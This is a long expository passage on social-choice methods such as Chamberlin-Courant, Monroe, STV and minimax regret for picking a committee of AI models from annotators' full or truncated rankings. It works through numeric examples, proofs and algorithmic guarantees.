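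Even without a guarantee, a developer can easily run the test on a committee chosen by another rule. For each model left out, the developer counts the annotators who prefer it to every committee member. In the example with 100 annotators, the count for X would be 51, a strong reason to add a third seat, which would give everyone their first choice.

### Monroe's balanced groups

In Monroe's 1995 variant of the rule, the number of annotators each member represents can differ by at most one, so a group's size affects how many seats it gets. In the election with three parties, each of the four members must represent four voters. The eight supporters of X need two members, so the fourth seat goes to x2. Monroe's rule still does not satisfy proportionality for solid coalitions. In the election with nine voters, a, b and c can represent three voters each without anyone losing a point, so Monroe's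 rule also leaves out d.

Balancing the groups can assign someone a model they like less. For the thirteen annotators, Monroe's rule picks A and B, as Chamberlin-Courant does, but eight people prefer A to B and A may represent only seven, so one of them must move to B. The total score suffers least if that person is one of the three who rank C first, all of whom rank B last. If people could choose from a menu of the selected models, this person would ignore the assignment and use A, so equal groups help there only if each model can serve a limited number of people.

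Elkind and colleagues found another drawback of Monroe's rule. Two sets of voters can each elect the same committee, yet elect a different one when their ballots are combined. This can't happen under Chamberlin-Courant, because a committee's score on the combined ballots is the sum of its scores on the two sets. A developer who got the same committee from rankings collected in two countries could merge the data without changing the committee.

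### The worst-off annotator

A and B leave three of the thirteen annotators with their third choice. A developer who prefers A and D for that reason could replace the sum in the Chamberlin-Courant formula with a minimum. The rule then picks the committee whose least satisfied annotator has the highest score. Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi credit this version to a 2013 paper by Betzler and colleagues in *The Chamberlin-Courant Rule and the k-Scoring Rules* (2018).

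The table gives each measure for all six pairs. The last column shows the largest number of annotators who prefer the same model outside the pair to both models in it.

| Committee | Sum of scores | Lowest score | Sum under Monroe's rule | Support for an absent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 33 | 1 | 32 | 3 |
| A and D | 31 | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| B and D | 31 | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| A and C | 29 | 1 | 26 | 5 |
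| B and C | 29 | 1 | 26 | 5 |
| C and D | 29 | 2 | 23 | 5 |

The worst-off version gives the same score to all three pairs that include D, even though A and D have a higher sum than C and D. In practice it needs the sum as a tie-break, which would still leave A and D tied with B and D.

It also ignores how many people hold each ranking. Suppose 5,000 people shared each of the first two rankings and only one person ranked C first. Choosing A and D over A and B would then move 5,000 people from their first choice to their second so that one person could move from their third to their second. A careless annotator could have the same effect as a sincere one. When points are summed instead, a single ranking of four models can change a committee's total by at most three points.

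Ranks can't show how bad a third choice is, so a developer can also ask annotators which models they would be unwilling to use. The developer can then choose the committee with the highest sum among those that leave nobody, or almost nobody, without an acceptable model. This seems a better way to protect the worst-off annotators than relying on ranks alone.

Whether the pair A and D is locally stable also depends on the threshold. Five of the thirteen annotators, or 38%, prefer B to both A and D. The pair is therefore stable under the 1/k limit of a half, but not under the stricter limit of a third. The pair A and B is stable under both limits.

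### Near-duplicate models

Adding D2, a slightly worse copy of D, to the thirteen annotators' rankings gave D a seat. The change came from the three annotators who rank C first. Before D2 was added, getting A instead of D was one point worse for each of them. With D2 ranked between D and A, it is two points worse, and every further copy adds another point. The rule now gives more weight to these three annotators' preference for D over A, although nobody's opinion of A or D has changed.

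The rule seldom seats both a model and its copy on the committee when another model would help somebody more. If everyone ranks D2 just below D, adding D2 to a committee that includes D gains nothing, and if some people prefer D2, it adds at most one point for each of them. Once everyone has their first choice, however, any model can fill the remaining seats. Elkind and colleagues note the extreme case in which all voters have the same ranking. Every committee that includes the top candidate then ties, whereas Monroe's rule picks the top k. For a menu, it would be cheaper to leave the spare seats empty.

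The approval version can avoid the problem with copies if annotators judge each model on its own. If adding D2 doesn't change anyone's mind about A or B, every committee that was possible before keeps its score. Scores can change if a developer derives approvals from rankings, say by counting the top two places as approvals, because D2 can then push another model out of the top two.

### Adding a model later

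Developers often start with one model and add others when they can support more. For the thirteen annotators, a developer who followed the rule at each step would launch D, replace it with A and B when there was room for two models, and then add C, not D, as the third.

A rule is committee monotone if its committee for k + 1 seats always contains its committee for k. Chamberlin-Courant is not committee monotone, and *Monotonicity axioms in approval-based multi-winner voting rules* (2017) shows the same for the approval version. Elkind and colleagues prove that a rule has this property exactly when it amounts to ranking the options once and taking the top k. They see good reasons for a representative rule to lack it. If voters range from left to right, a centrist is the natural choice for one seat, but for two seats a moderate from each side may represent people better.

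Still, withdrawing a model annoys the people who use it, and a developer can avoid this in two ways. One is to keep the models already chosen and add whichever model raises the score most. Starting from D, this gives a pair with 31 points instead of 33 and a committee of three with 36 instead of 39. Elkind and colleagues point out that this method can choose a compromise candidate early and keep it after it no longer represents anyone.

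The alternative, from Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, starts with all the options and applies a rule repeatedly to remove one at a time, which always produces nested committees. With Chamberlin-Courant and the thirteen annotators, this removes D first, then C, then B. Reversing that order means launching A, then adding B, then C. The committees of two and three are the best possible, but A alone scores 23 points, while D, the best single model, would have scored 26. A developer who expects to expand soon should still launch with A.

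Munagala and colleagues show that some loss is unavoidable in general by constructing elections in which every nested method misses their random benchmark by at least 1.5%. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues prove that the downward method preserves proportionality for solid coalitions if the original rule satisfies it, so a developer could apply the method to the single transferable vote and keep that guarantee. They also prove that nested committees are incompatible with Rank-JR, the weakest of several conditions that extend justified representation to rankings.

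Adding a model to a committee never increases the number of annotators who prefer an outside model to every member, so a stable committee stays almost stable as it grows. If no outside model is preferred to both members of a two-model committee by more than half the annotators, the same is true after a third model joins, although the limit for three is a third. Haghtalab and colleagues use this fact to build a leaderboard whose top k is approximately stable for every k. They find committees of one, two, four, eight and so on, and list them one after another. In the worst case, this multiplies the permitted share of dissatisfied annotators by four.

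### Majority preferences

Diss and colleagues give an example in which the rule and the majority disagree completely. Twenty-two voters rank four candidates, and there are two seats:

- Four voters rank them a, b, c, d.
- Four rank them a, d, c, b.
- Four rank them c, b, d, a.
- Four rank them b, c, d, a.
- Six rank them d, b, c, a.

A majority prefers each of b and c to both other candidates, by 14 votes to 8 over a and by 12 to 10 over d. But the Chamberlin-Courant rule picks a and b, with 56 points, and gives b and c 48, the lowest score of any pair. It includes a, whom 14 of the 22 voters rank last, because the other eight rank a first and would otherwise be represented by a candidate they rank lower.

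To see how typical this is, Diss and colleagues calculated how often several rules choose the pairwise majority's committee when there is one. They considered up to six candidates and treated every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings as equally likely. Chamberlin-Courant chose that committee less often than taking the highest Borda totals did, but more often than counting first places did. For committees of two or more, it usually agreed with counting first places.

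That agreement is exact when only one candidate is left out. Everyone who ranks that candidate first is represented by their second choice and loses a point, and nobody else loses anything, so the rule drops the candidate with the fewest first-place rankings. A developer who has four models and room for three could therefore ask each annotator only for their favourite.

Choosing the majority's committee would defeat the purpose of having several models. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, 1,000 voters choose ten of twenty candidates, with 501 ranking them in one order and 499 in the reverse order. The only committee that passes the majority test is the first group's top ten, while a Chamberlin-Courant committee includes both groups' favourites.

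## Proofs about rankings that stop early

Almost all of these results assume that every annotator ranks every option, but voters in real ranked elections often rank only some. Graham-Squire and colleagues objected in 2024 that theorists frequently test voting rules as if every ballot were complete, and that has only partly changed since. Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Practice*, knew of only one earlier empirical study of short ballots in multiwinner ranked elections, which covered six city council elections in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Lieberman and Jones (2026), in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, found that work on multiwinner ranked elections still frequently assumes complete preferences.

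Some theorists have begun to extend their results to rankings that stop early. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) shows that several rules for repeated elections keep their guarantees with such rankings. But checking whether an outcome is proportional can become coNP-complete even when each ballot leaves out only two candidates, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

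Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023) give two reasons for short ballots in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*. Some voters choose to stop early, and some election rules limit how many candidates voters can rank. Minneapolis allows three and New York City allows five. An annotation interface can also impose a limit, such as by asking for the top three of twenty models.

The meaning of a missing model depends on why the ranking stopped. An annotator who was free to continue may find the remaining models useless, or may never have tried them. An annotator who was limited to three models may like a fourth almost as much as the third. Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, consider the second case. They suppose that voters may well have a full ranking in mind but are asked only for the top of it.

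### Points for a committee with no listed member

The Chamberlin-Courant rule works as usual when a committee includes at least one model that an annotator listed. Before the rule can run, someone must also decide how many points a committee gets from an annotator who listed none of its models.

Suppose there are m options and the annotator lists t of them. Three conventions are common:

- Pessimistic scoring gives 0 points, as if every unlisted option were last.
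- Optimistic scoring gives m − t − 1 points, the score for the next free place on the ballot.
- Averaged scoring gives (m − t − 1)/2 points, the mean score of all the free places.

The pessimistic and optimistic versions come from *Campaigns for Lazy Voters*, where Baumeister, Faliszewski and colleagues used them for elections with one winner. Graham-Squire and colleagues applied them to Chamberlin-Courant. In *The Borda class*, Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021) credit the averaged version to Michael Dummett. All three versions give the same result on complete ballots.

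Averaged scoring was designed for single options, and it is too low for a committee. The annotator's representative is the best of k members, and the best of several unknown models probably stands above the middle. If the unlisted options are equally likely to be in any order, a committee of k unlisted members earns on average

(m − t) − (m − t + 1)/(k + 1)

points. With one seat this reduces to (m − t − 1)/2. With four models, one of them listed, and two seats, it gives about 1.67 points where the simple average gives 1.

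Neither pessimistic nor optimistic scoring describes a ranking that anyone could hold. Pessimistic scoring gives a committee of two unlisted models 0 points, but any complete ranking would give it at least 1, because the two models can't both be last. Optimistic scoring puts every unlisted model in the next free place, which only one of them can occupy. The pessimistic 0 is better read as a decision to treat unlisted models as being of no use to the annotator than as an estimate of their rank.

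### The thirteen annotators with five short ballots

In the earlier example, five annotators ranked the models A, D, B, C, five ranked them B, D, A, C, and three ranked them C, D, A, B. Now suppose the first five rank only A. Each of their ballots then gives B, C and D 0 points apiece under pessimistic scoring, 1 under averaged scoring and 2 under optimistic scoring.

| Committee | Pessimistic | Averaged | Optimistic | Complete rankings |
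|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| A and D | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| A and C | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| B and C | 24 | 29 | 34 | 29 |
| B and D | 21 | 26 | 31 | 31 |
| C and D | 19 | 24 | 29 | 29 |

Pessimistic and averaged scoring pick A and B, as the complete rankings do. Optimistic scoring picks B and C, which leaves out the only model the five annotators listed. With the adjusted average for committees, B and C would score about 32.3, and A and B would still win narrowly.

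The upset happens because optimistic scoring can give a short ballot little weight. Replacing A with C in the committee of A and B gains 2 points from each of the three annotators who rank C first, or 6 in all. It loses only 1 point from each of the five, because optimistic scoring assumes that their second choice is on the new committee. The loss from each would be 2 points under the complete rankings and 3 under pessimistic scoring.

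A ballot that lists t of the m options can favour one committee over another by at most t points under optimistic scoring, m − 1 under pessimistic scoring and (m + t − 1)/2 under averaged scoring. With twenty models, an annotator who lists only one can favour a committee by at most 1 point under optimistic scoring, 19 under pessimistic scoring and 10 under averaged scoring. For an annotator who ranks all twenty, the maximum is 19 points under all three.

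B and C can be the best committee only if all five annotators put B or C second. If even one of them put D second, A and B would at least tie. Optimistic scoring therefore leaves A out by assuming the only pattern of second choices that would justify it.

Pessimistic scoring can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving short ballots too much weight. Terzopoulou and Endriss describe nine voters who choose one of four options. Four voters list only *a*. The other five rank *a* last and order the remaining options so that *b*, *c* and *d* get 10 points each. Under pessimistic scoring, *a* wins with 12 points, although a majority considers it the worst option. Averaged scoring would give the other three 14 points each.

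Option *a* would not win however the four short ballots were completed. Whatever order the four voters gave *b*, *c* and *d*, they would add a total of 12 points to the 30 those options already have between them. The three would then average 14 points, so at least one would beat *a*. Chamberlin-Courant with one seat is the Borda rule, so this example shows that pessimistic scoring can choose a committee that is not best under any possible full rankings.

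The right convention depends on why the ballots are incomplete. If the interface tells annotators to list every model they would be willing to use, it is fair to give the rest 0 points. If it limits them to three, the adjusted average makes more sense, because leaving out a fourth model is then not evidence against it. Optimistic scoring is hard to justify in either case when ballots differ in length, because it gives the least weight to annotators who were asked to rank the fewest models.

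When there are many models and the lists are short, pessimistic scoring also makes the rule behave much like the approval version of Chamberlin-Courant, with each list treated as a set of approvals. With thirty models, for example, an annotator's three listed models get 29, 28 and 27 points and all others get 0, so whether a committee includes any listed model matters far more than which one it includes.

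### Reasons to shorten or pad a ballot

When an annotator adds models to the end of a list, committees that already contained a listed model keep the same score, because that annotator's representative doesn't change. The other committees can gain points under pessimistic scoring, because an added model now earns something, and can lose points under optimistic scoring, because the next free place is further down.

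Lieberman and Jones use this argument to prove that listing more options can harm but never help the options already on the ballot under pessimistic scoring, and can help but never harm them under optimistic scoring.

Their example for the pessimistic case has sixteen voters, four candidates and two seats:

- Five voters list only *a*.
- Four list only *b*.
- Six list only *c*.
- One lists *d*, then *b*.

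The committee of *a* and *c* wins with 33 points, one more than *b* and *c*. If one of the five supporters of *a* adds *b* as a second choice, *b* and *c* win instead with 34 points, so that voter does better by not listing *b*.

Optimistic scoring has the opposite effect on the thirteen annotators. If two of the five who wrote "A" add D after it, the pair B and C falls from 34 points to 32, and the pair A and B wins. These two add D honestly, but two annotators who had never tried D would have had the same reason to list it. Optimistic scoring therefore rewards people for inventing an order among models they know nothing about.

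With averaged scoring either problem can arise, since an added model gains points and the models still unlisted lose some.

Lieberman and Jones think protection against padding matters more when voters don't know all the candidates, because many honest ballots will then be short. This favours pessimistic scoring when annotators face a large pool of models. For a panel of experts who have tested every model, Lieberman and Jones would put more weight on making it safe to rank them all, which favours optimistic scoring. Their proofs show that such manipulation is possible, but not how often it would succeed or how often an attempt would backfire because the annotator had misjudged the other ballots.

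### Removing ballots that list only losers

A developer may have to discard ballots after choosing a committee, perhaps because a batch turns out to come from a bot that always voted for one model. Graham-Squire and colleagues propose three criteria for what should happen when such ballots disappear:

- If the removed ballots list only losing options, the committee should stay the same.
- If they list only winning options, and all of those options keep their seats, the committee should stay the same.
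- If they list only winning options, and some of those options lose their seats, the other winners should keep theirs.

Chamberlin-Courant meets the first two and fails the third. The proofs assume that the rule breaks ties by a fixed order of committees.

For the first criterion, let W be the winning committee and take a ballot that lists no member of W. Any committee with a listed member gets a higher score from this ballot than W does, and any other committee gets the same score as W. Removing the ballot therefore lowers every rival's score by at least as much as it lowers W's, so W still wins, however many such ballots the developer removes.

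The argument works for all the conventions above, because each gives fewer points to a committee with no listed member than to a committee with one. Under pessimistic scoring, W loses no points.

### Removing ballots that list only winners

The second proof compares W with V, the committee that wins after the removal. By assumption, every option on the removed ballots belongs to both W and V. Each removed ballot's first choice is therefore in both committees, so the ballot gave each committee m − 1 points. Removing these ballots lowers both scores equally. Before the removal, W scored at least as high as V and would have won a tie between them. The same is true after the removal. Since V is the winner then, V must be W.

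This result helps a developer who finds that a batch of ballots ranking only A was fake. If A keeps its seat when the developer reruns the rule without those ballots, the other seats will not change.

Three annotators are enough to show how the third criterion fails. There are four models and two seats, and scoring is pessimistic:

- One annotator lists only A.
- One lists C, then B.
- One lists D, then B.

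A and B win with 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points, ahead of C and D, which have 6. Without the first annotator, A and B have 4 points and C and D still have 6. So C and D win, and both A and B lose their seats, even though the missing annotator never mentioned B.

Optimistic scoring doesn't prevent this. In an example with a fifth model, E, three annotators list only A, one ranks the models C, B, E, D, A, and one ranks them D, B, E, C, A. The pair A and B wins with 18 points, and the next-best pairs score 17. If the three short ballots are removed, C and D win instead.

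This is not obviously a flaw in the rule. While A held one seat, the other had to serve two annotators with different favourites, and B was their shared second choice. When A's supporter left, both seats were free, so each of the two could have their favourite. Chamberlin-Courant drops compromise options for the same reason when a committee grows from one seat to two. A rule that always kept B would serve the remaining annotators worse.

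### Rules that use a quota

The two best-known proportional rules for ranked ballots fail even the first criterion. Both give an option a seat once enough voters support it, and that threshold depends on how many people voted.

Under the single transferable vote, an option wins by reaching a quota of first places, which is the number of ballots divided by k + 1, rounded down, plus one. If a winner has more than the quota, each of its ballots passes an equal share of the surplus to the next choice on that ballot. If no option reaches the quota, the one with the fewest votes drops out and its ballots go to their next choices.

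Suppose 100 annotators fill two seats:

- 50 list A, then B.
- 10 list only B.
- 27 list only C.
- 13 list only D.

The quota is 34. A wins a seat, and its surplus of 16 votes goes to B, which then has 26. D is eliminated first, then B, which is one vote behind C, so the committee is A and C. If the developer removes the 13 ballots that name only D, the quota falls to 30. A's surplus grows to 20, B reaches exactly 30, and the committee becomes A and B. The ballots for D therefore decided whether B or C won the second seat. Chamberlin-Courant picks A and C with or without those ballots.

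The single transferable vote can also fail the second criterion. Suppose 30 annotators list only A, 30 list A then B, 16 list only B and 24 list only C. A has 60 votes against a quota of 34. Half of its surplus of 26 goes to B, who beats C by 29 to 24. Without the 30 ballots that list only A, the quota falls to 24, so A and C both reach it immediately and B loses its seat to C.

There is some logic in this, because the ballots that listed only A helped to fill A's quota and so left the supporters of A and B with more of their votes to pass on. But when the goal is to choose a menu of models, it matters little whose votes elected A.

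The expanding approvals rule counts each annotator's first choice as an approval, then the first two choices, then the first three, and so on. Whenever an option reaches the quota, it wins a seat and its supporters together lose one quota of voting weight. When a ranking stops early, the rule can count the unlisted options as approved either as soon as the list ends or only in the last round. Bardal and colleagues found little difference between the two versions in practice and preferred the second.

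That version also fails the first criterion. Suppose 40 annotators list only A, 31 list C then B, 17 list only B and 12 list only D. With two seats the quota is 34, so only A wins a seat in the first round. The second round also counts second choices, so B has 48 approvals and takes the other seat. Without the 12 ballots for D, the quota is 30, and A and C both win seats in the first round.

Graham-Squire and colleagues conjectured that any rule satisfying proportionality for solid coalitions must fail the first criterion. In their work on committee monotonicity, Aziz and colleagues refuted this with their own rule, Solid Coalition Refinement. For each group of annotators who put the same set of options at the top, the rule divides the group's size by one more than the number of seats the set already holds. The group with the highest result has the strongest claim to the next seat. The rule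 then repeats the comparison among smaller sets inside that group's set until one option is left.

In the example with 100 annotators, A takes the first seat. The 50 who put A and B at the top now have a claim of 50/2 = 25, which is less than C's 27, so C takes the second. The calculation doesn't use the total number of ballots, so the result is the same whether or not the developer removes the 13 ballots for D.

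More generally, an annotator counts towards a group only if they list every option in its set. Someone who lists only losers can't belong to any of the groups that decided a seat, so deleting that ballot doesn't change those groups. A developer can therefore have both proportionality for groups and protection against blocs of losing ballots, although not with the rules that most elections use. With the thirteen annotators and their five short ballots, Solid Coalition Refinement picks A and B.

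### What complete rankings might have changed

Chamberlin-Courant does well on these criteria, and Graham-Squire and colleagues also counted how often each rule breaks them in Scottish elections. But all three criteria compare a set of short ballots with a subset of those ballots, and none concerns the options that annotators left out. A rule that always chose A and B regardless of the ballots would pass all three.

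A committee can satisfy the criteria and still differ from the one that complete rankings would give. In the earlier election with seven models and two seats, complete rankings gave the seats to Y and Z, although 51 of the 100 annotators ranked X first. If everyone lists only a first choice, the rule picks X and Y, the two models with the most first places. This holds under every scoring convention, because each then scores a committee by the number of annotators whose listed model is on it.

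The short ballots give a different, arguably better committee here than the full ballots do, and checking whether the conventions agree would not have revealed the change.

The worst-case loss is large. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019) studies the Borda rule with one winner, when every voter lists the same number of options. If voters list t of m options, the best guarantee a deterministic rule can offer is a winner with roughly t/m of the highest possible score. With thirty options and three listed, that is about a tenth. The guarantee is this weak because two options can look equally good on the short ballots when one comes just below the cut on most rankings and the other comes last, so the rule may pick the worse one.

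Preferences are rarely as difficult as the worst case. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (2013) tested approximate methods for the Chamberlin-Courant and Monroe rules on shortened rankings. On Netflix data, its deterministic methods needed only about the top 8% of each ranking to reach their best scores, even in small elections. In small elections with artificial preferences, they needed about 40%. These figures are for the committee's score, and a committee with different members can score nearly as high.

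A developer can partly check the result by running the rule under several conventions. If the committees differ, the choice depends on preferences that annotators haven't stated, and the developer can ask about those. Lu and Boutilier avoid choosing a convention by picking the committee with the smallest maximum regret over all completions. For the thirteen annotators, one more answer could be enough, because no other pair can beat A and B if any of the five who wrote "A" names D as a second choice.

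## Computing a committee, and a safe one when rankings are incomplete

To compare committees over all completions of the partial rankings, a developer must first be able to compare them on complete rankings. This is easy when there are few models to choose from but can be impossible when there are many.

### Searching for the best committee

With complete rankings, the simplest method is to score every possible committee and keep the best. Choosing 3 of 20 models gives 1,140 committees, which a computer can score almost instantly. Choosing 5 of 100 gives about 75 million, which a desktop computer can score in minutes for a thousand annotators. Choosing 10 of 100 gives about 17 trillion, too many to score one by one.

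No known algorithm avoids this growth in every case. The problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems for which none is known. One proof in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* uses the vertex-cover problem, a standard hard problem in which one picks k points in a network so that every line touches a chosen point. In the proof, each point becomes an option, and each line becomes an annotator who ranks the line's two endpoints first and a long list of filler options below them. Finding k options that include a favourite for every annotator is then the same as finding k points that touch every line.

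NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and fast exact methods exist when there are few seats or when preferences follow a single line, such as from cautious to permissive. In other cases, a developer can use an integer-programming solver. One yes-or-no variable for each option records whether it is on the committee, and another for each annotator-option pair records whether that option represents that annotator. Each annotator must have exactly one representative, which must be on the committee, and the solver looks for the highest total score. It can often rule out many committees at once, but it may still take too long on a large election.

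### The greedy algorithm

Lu and Boutilier proposed a faster method that builds the committee one seat at a time:

1. Start with an empty committee, which scores 0.
2. For each remaining option, work out what the committee would score with that option added.
3. Add the option that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat the last two steps until all k seats are full.

Choosing 5 of 100 models this way takes 490 evaluations instead of 75 million. It doesn't always find the best committee. With the thirteen complete rankings, starting from D leads to a pair that scores 2 points less than A and B.

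The algorithm has a guarantee because adding options has diminishing returns. A new option helps an annotator only if they prefer it to their current representative, and that representative tends to be better when the committee has more members. With the thirteen annotators, adding A raises the score by 23 points if the committee is empty, 13 if it contains only B, and 5 if it contains B and D.

Suppose that the committee built so far is g points short of the best one. Adding all k members of the best committee at once would close the gap. With diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them separately must come to at least g in total, so at least one of them would gain g/k or more. The greedy algorithm picks an option at least as good as that one, so every step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps,

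greedy score ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × best score ≥ (1 − 1/e) × best score

The last figure is about 63%. With few seats the first expression gives a better guarantee, 75% for two seats and 70% for three.

Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, point out that the approval version is the same as the maximum coverage problem, and cite a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless P = NP. Borda scores allow a higher guarantee, because every annotator has to rank some options highly.

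### Stronger guarantees for Borda scores

*Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* gives Algorithm P, which relies on this. It sets a cutoff of x places and repeatedly adds the option that appears in the top x of the most annotators not yet covered. With m options, at least one must be in the top x of at least a share x/m of those annotators, so each step covers at least that share of them. The cutoff is m × w/k, where w is the number that satisfies w × e^w = k. For k = 10 seats and m = 100 options, the cutoff is the top 18 places.

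The algorithm achieves at least 1 − 2w/k of the best score, which is 65% for a committee of ten and 93% for a committee of a hundred. For smaller committees, a developer can search exhaustively. Together, the two methods can get as close to the best score as desired in polynomial time, but this is mainly of theoretical interest, because guaranteeing 90% this way would require an exhaustive search for any committee of fewer than about sixty members.

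Munagala and colleagues later made the guarantees more practical by proving that the ordinary greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 2/(k + 1) of the best score, which is 82% with ten seats. They also analysed a variant, the Banzhaf algorithm. At each step, it adds the option that would give the highest average score if the remaining seats were filled at random. It achieves at least 1 − 1/(k + 1) of the best score, which is 75% with three seats and 91% with ten. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in general.

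The Banzhaf algorithm also finds the best pair for the thirteen annotators. With a random partner, A and B would each average 31 points, D about 30.3 and C 29, so the algorithm starts with A or B and then adds the other. D is the best model on its own, but it gains less from a partner than A or B does.

The greedy pair gets 94% of the best score, but it leaves annotators a total of 8 places below their first choices, a third more than the 6 for A and B. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep this total within any fixed multiple of the minimum, unless P = NP. In the vertex-cover example, an annotator without a favourite on the committee would have to go far down the list of fillers to find a member. An algorithm with such a guarantee would have to avoid this whenever possible, and so would solve the vertex-cover problem.

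An approximate method can also lead to disputes, because someone may later find a better committee from the same rankings. The paper suggests either adopting the algorithm as the official rule, or publishing the rankings and inviting people to submit better committees before a deadline. A developer choosing three models from twenty can avoid such disputes by checking every possible committee.

Algorithm P also has a guarantee for truncated rankings. If annotators list their top Q options, and Q is no more than the usual cutoff, the algorithm achieves at least

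(m − Q)/(m − 1) × (1 − e^(−Qk/m))

of the score that everyone's first choice would give. For a parliament of 460 members and 6,000 candidates, as in Poland, listing 30 candidates is enough for 90%. For 5 of 100 models, listing 20 guarantees only 51%. These figures hold for any set of rankings, including the least favourable. Once a developer has some answers, it is possible to say something more precise about each committee.

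### Maximum regret

Graham-Squire and colleagues' optimistic and pessimistic conventions fill in missing points by a fixed formula. In 2013, Lu and Boutilier instead considered the worst a committee could do under any rankings consistent with the answers given. Their 2020 paper, *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, develops this worst-case approach further.

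A completion v of everyone's answers contains one full ranking for each annotator, consistent with what that annotator has said. If S(W, v) is the Chamberlin-Courant score of committee W under v, the pairwise maximum regret of choosing W instead of a rival committee V is

PMR(W, V) = max over completions v of [S(V, v) − S(W, v)]

This is the most points by which V could beat W. It is negative if W is certain to win. The maximum regret of W is its result against the most damaging rival:

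MR(W) = max over committees V of PMR(W, V)

The method picks the committee for which this is smallest, and calls that smallest value the minimax regret:

MMR = min over committees W of MR(W)

If the minimax regret is 0, the chosen committee is best or tied for best under every completion of the annotators' rankings.

When the chosen committee's largest possible shortfall is above 0, the committee is safe but not necessarily the likeliest to be best, and it may even be certain not to be best. Lu and Boutilier construct an election with one winner in which voters give a point to each of their top two options. In one version, *b* has 20 points whatever the missing answers are. Either *a* or *c* must have at least 21, but nobody knows which, and one could have 31 while the other has only 10. Choosing *b* can therefore fall at most 11 points short of the best option, while choosing *a* or *c*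 could fall 21 short. A developer has a good reason to pick *b* if they must decide now, or to wait if they can ask more questions.

### An annotator's worst completion

The number of completions grows very quickly. An annotator who lists only one of twenty models has about 10^17 possible completions, and the developer would need to consider every combination of these across annotators.

Two observations make this manageable. A committee's score is a sum over annotators, and one annotator's missing answers place no restriction on another's. For a given W and V, the worst overall completion therefore combines each annotator's own worst completion:

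PMR(W, V) = Σᵢ max over completions of i's answers of [Sᵢ(V) − Sᵢ(W)]

The rival V has to be the same for everybody, so the developer still compares W with each rival separately.

We also don't need to list an annotator's completions, because counting is enough. Suppose the annotator's favourite member of the rival committee is x.

- **The annotator is sure to prefer some member of W to x.** W then does better for this annotator, and the worst completion makes its lead as small as possible. Count the options that must stand above x and are either members of W or below a member of W. The annotator's term is minus that number.
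- **No member of W is sure to beat x.** If x is itself in W, the term is 0. Otherwise, the worst completion places x above all of W, with as many other options as possible in between. An option can go there unless it belongs to W, must stand above x, or must stand below some member of W. The term is the number of options that can go there, plus one.

The developer repeats this for each member of V and keeps the largest result. The counts work because Borda scores fall by one point per place. With other scoring schemes, the developer has to place each option more carefully.

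### When five annotators list only A

Suppose again that five of the thirteen annotators write only "A", five rank the models B, D, A, C, and three rank them C, D, A, B. We compare the committee of A and B with the rival pair B and C. On the five short ballots, A ranks above both B and C, but one of those two could come directly after A, so each annotator's term is −1. The next five get their first choice, B, from either pair, so their terms are 0. The last three get their first choice, C, from the rival and their third, A, from the committee, so each adds 2. The total is −5 + 0 + 6 = 1.

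The table gives the most damaging rival for every pair.

| Committee | Rival | Five who list only A | Five with B first | Three with C first | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B and C | −5 | 0 | +6 | 1 |
| A and D | B and C | −5 | +5 | +3 | 3 |
| B and C | A and B | +10 | 0 | −6 | 4 |
| A and C | B and C | −5 | +10 | 0 | 5 |
| B and D | B and C | +5 | 0 | +3 | 8 |
| C and D | B and C | +5 | +5 | 0 | 10 |

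A and B have the smallest maximum regret. As before, another pair outscores them only if all five annotators put B or C second, for instance by ranking the models A, B, C, D. B and C would then score 34 points, while A and B would score 33. The same completion is the worst for A and D, which would score 31.

The worst completion for B and C has all five annotators ranking the models A, D, B, C, as they did in the complete version of the example. B and C then score 29, while A and B still score 33. Optimistic scoring chose B and C on these ballots, so that pair would have scored the full 4 points less than A and B.

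Minimax regret needs no convention for unlisted models, but it assumes that each annotator has a full ranking in mind and that every place in it is worth one point. Pessimistic scoring suits annotators better when they have no use for the models they left out.

### The cost of an exact answer

Lu and Boutilier's formula takes at most on the order of n × m × k² steps for one pair of committees, where n is the number of annotators. The exact method applies the formula to every committee and every rival, for a total of about n × m^(2k+1) × k² steps. Choosing 3 of 20 models means checking about 1.3 million pairs, which is easy. Choosing 5 of 100 means checking nearly 6 quadrillion, though a desktop computer could manage that election if the rankings were complete.

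Finding the committee with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard, since with complete rankings it is the ordinary Chamberlin-Courant problem. Lu and Boutilier also prove that deciding whether a given committee's maximum regret reaches a certain level is NP-complete. Their proof adds k dummy options that every annotator ranks below all the real ones, and takes the dummies as the committee. The committee that outperforms the dummies by the most is then the best committee of real options, so computing the maximum regret would mean solving the original problem.

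For larger elections, a greedy version starts with an empty committee and at each step adds the option with the smallest conditional maximum regret, which is the most by which the new committee could fall short of one with a different addition. Its running time grows with n × m³ × k². Choosing eight of fifty options with forty voters took about six seconds.

With the five short ballots, A is the single model with the smallest maximum regret. That regret is 3 points, because if all five annotators turn out to rank D second, D scores 26 to A's 23. The algorithm therefore picks A first, then B. Oddly, it does better here than the ordinary greedy algorithm, which has complete rankings but picks D first and ends up 2 points short.

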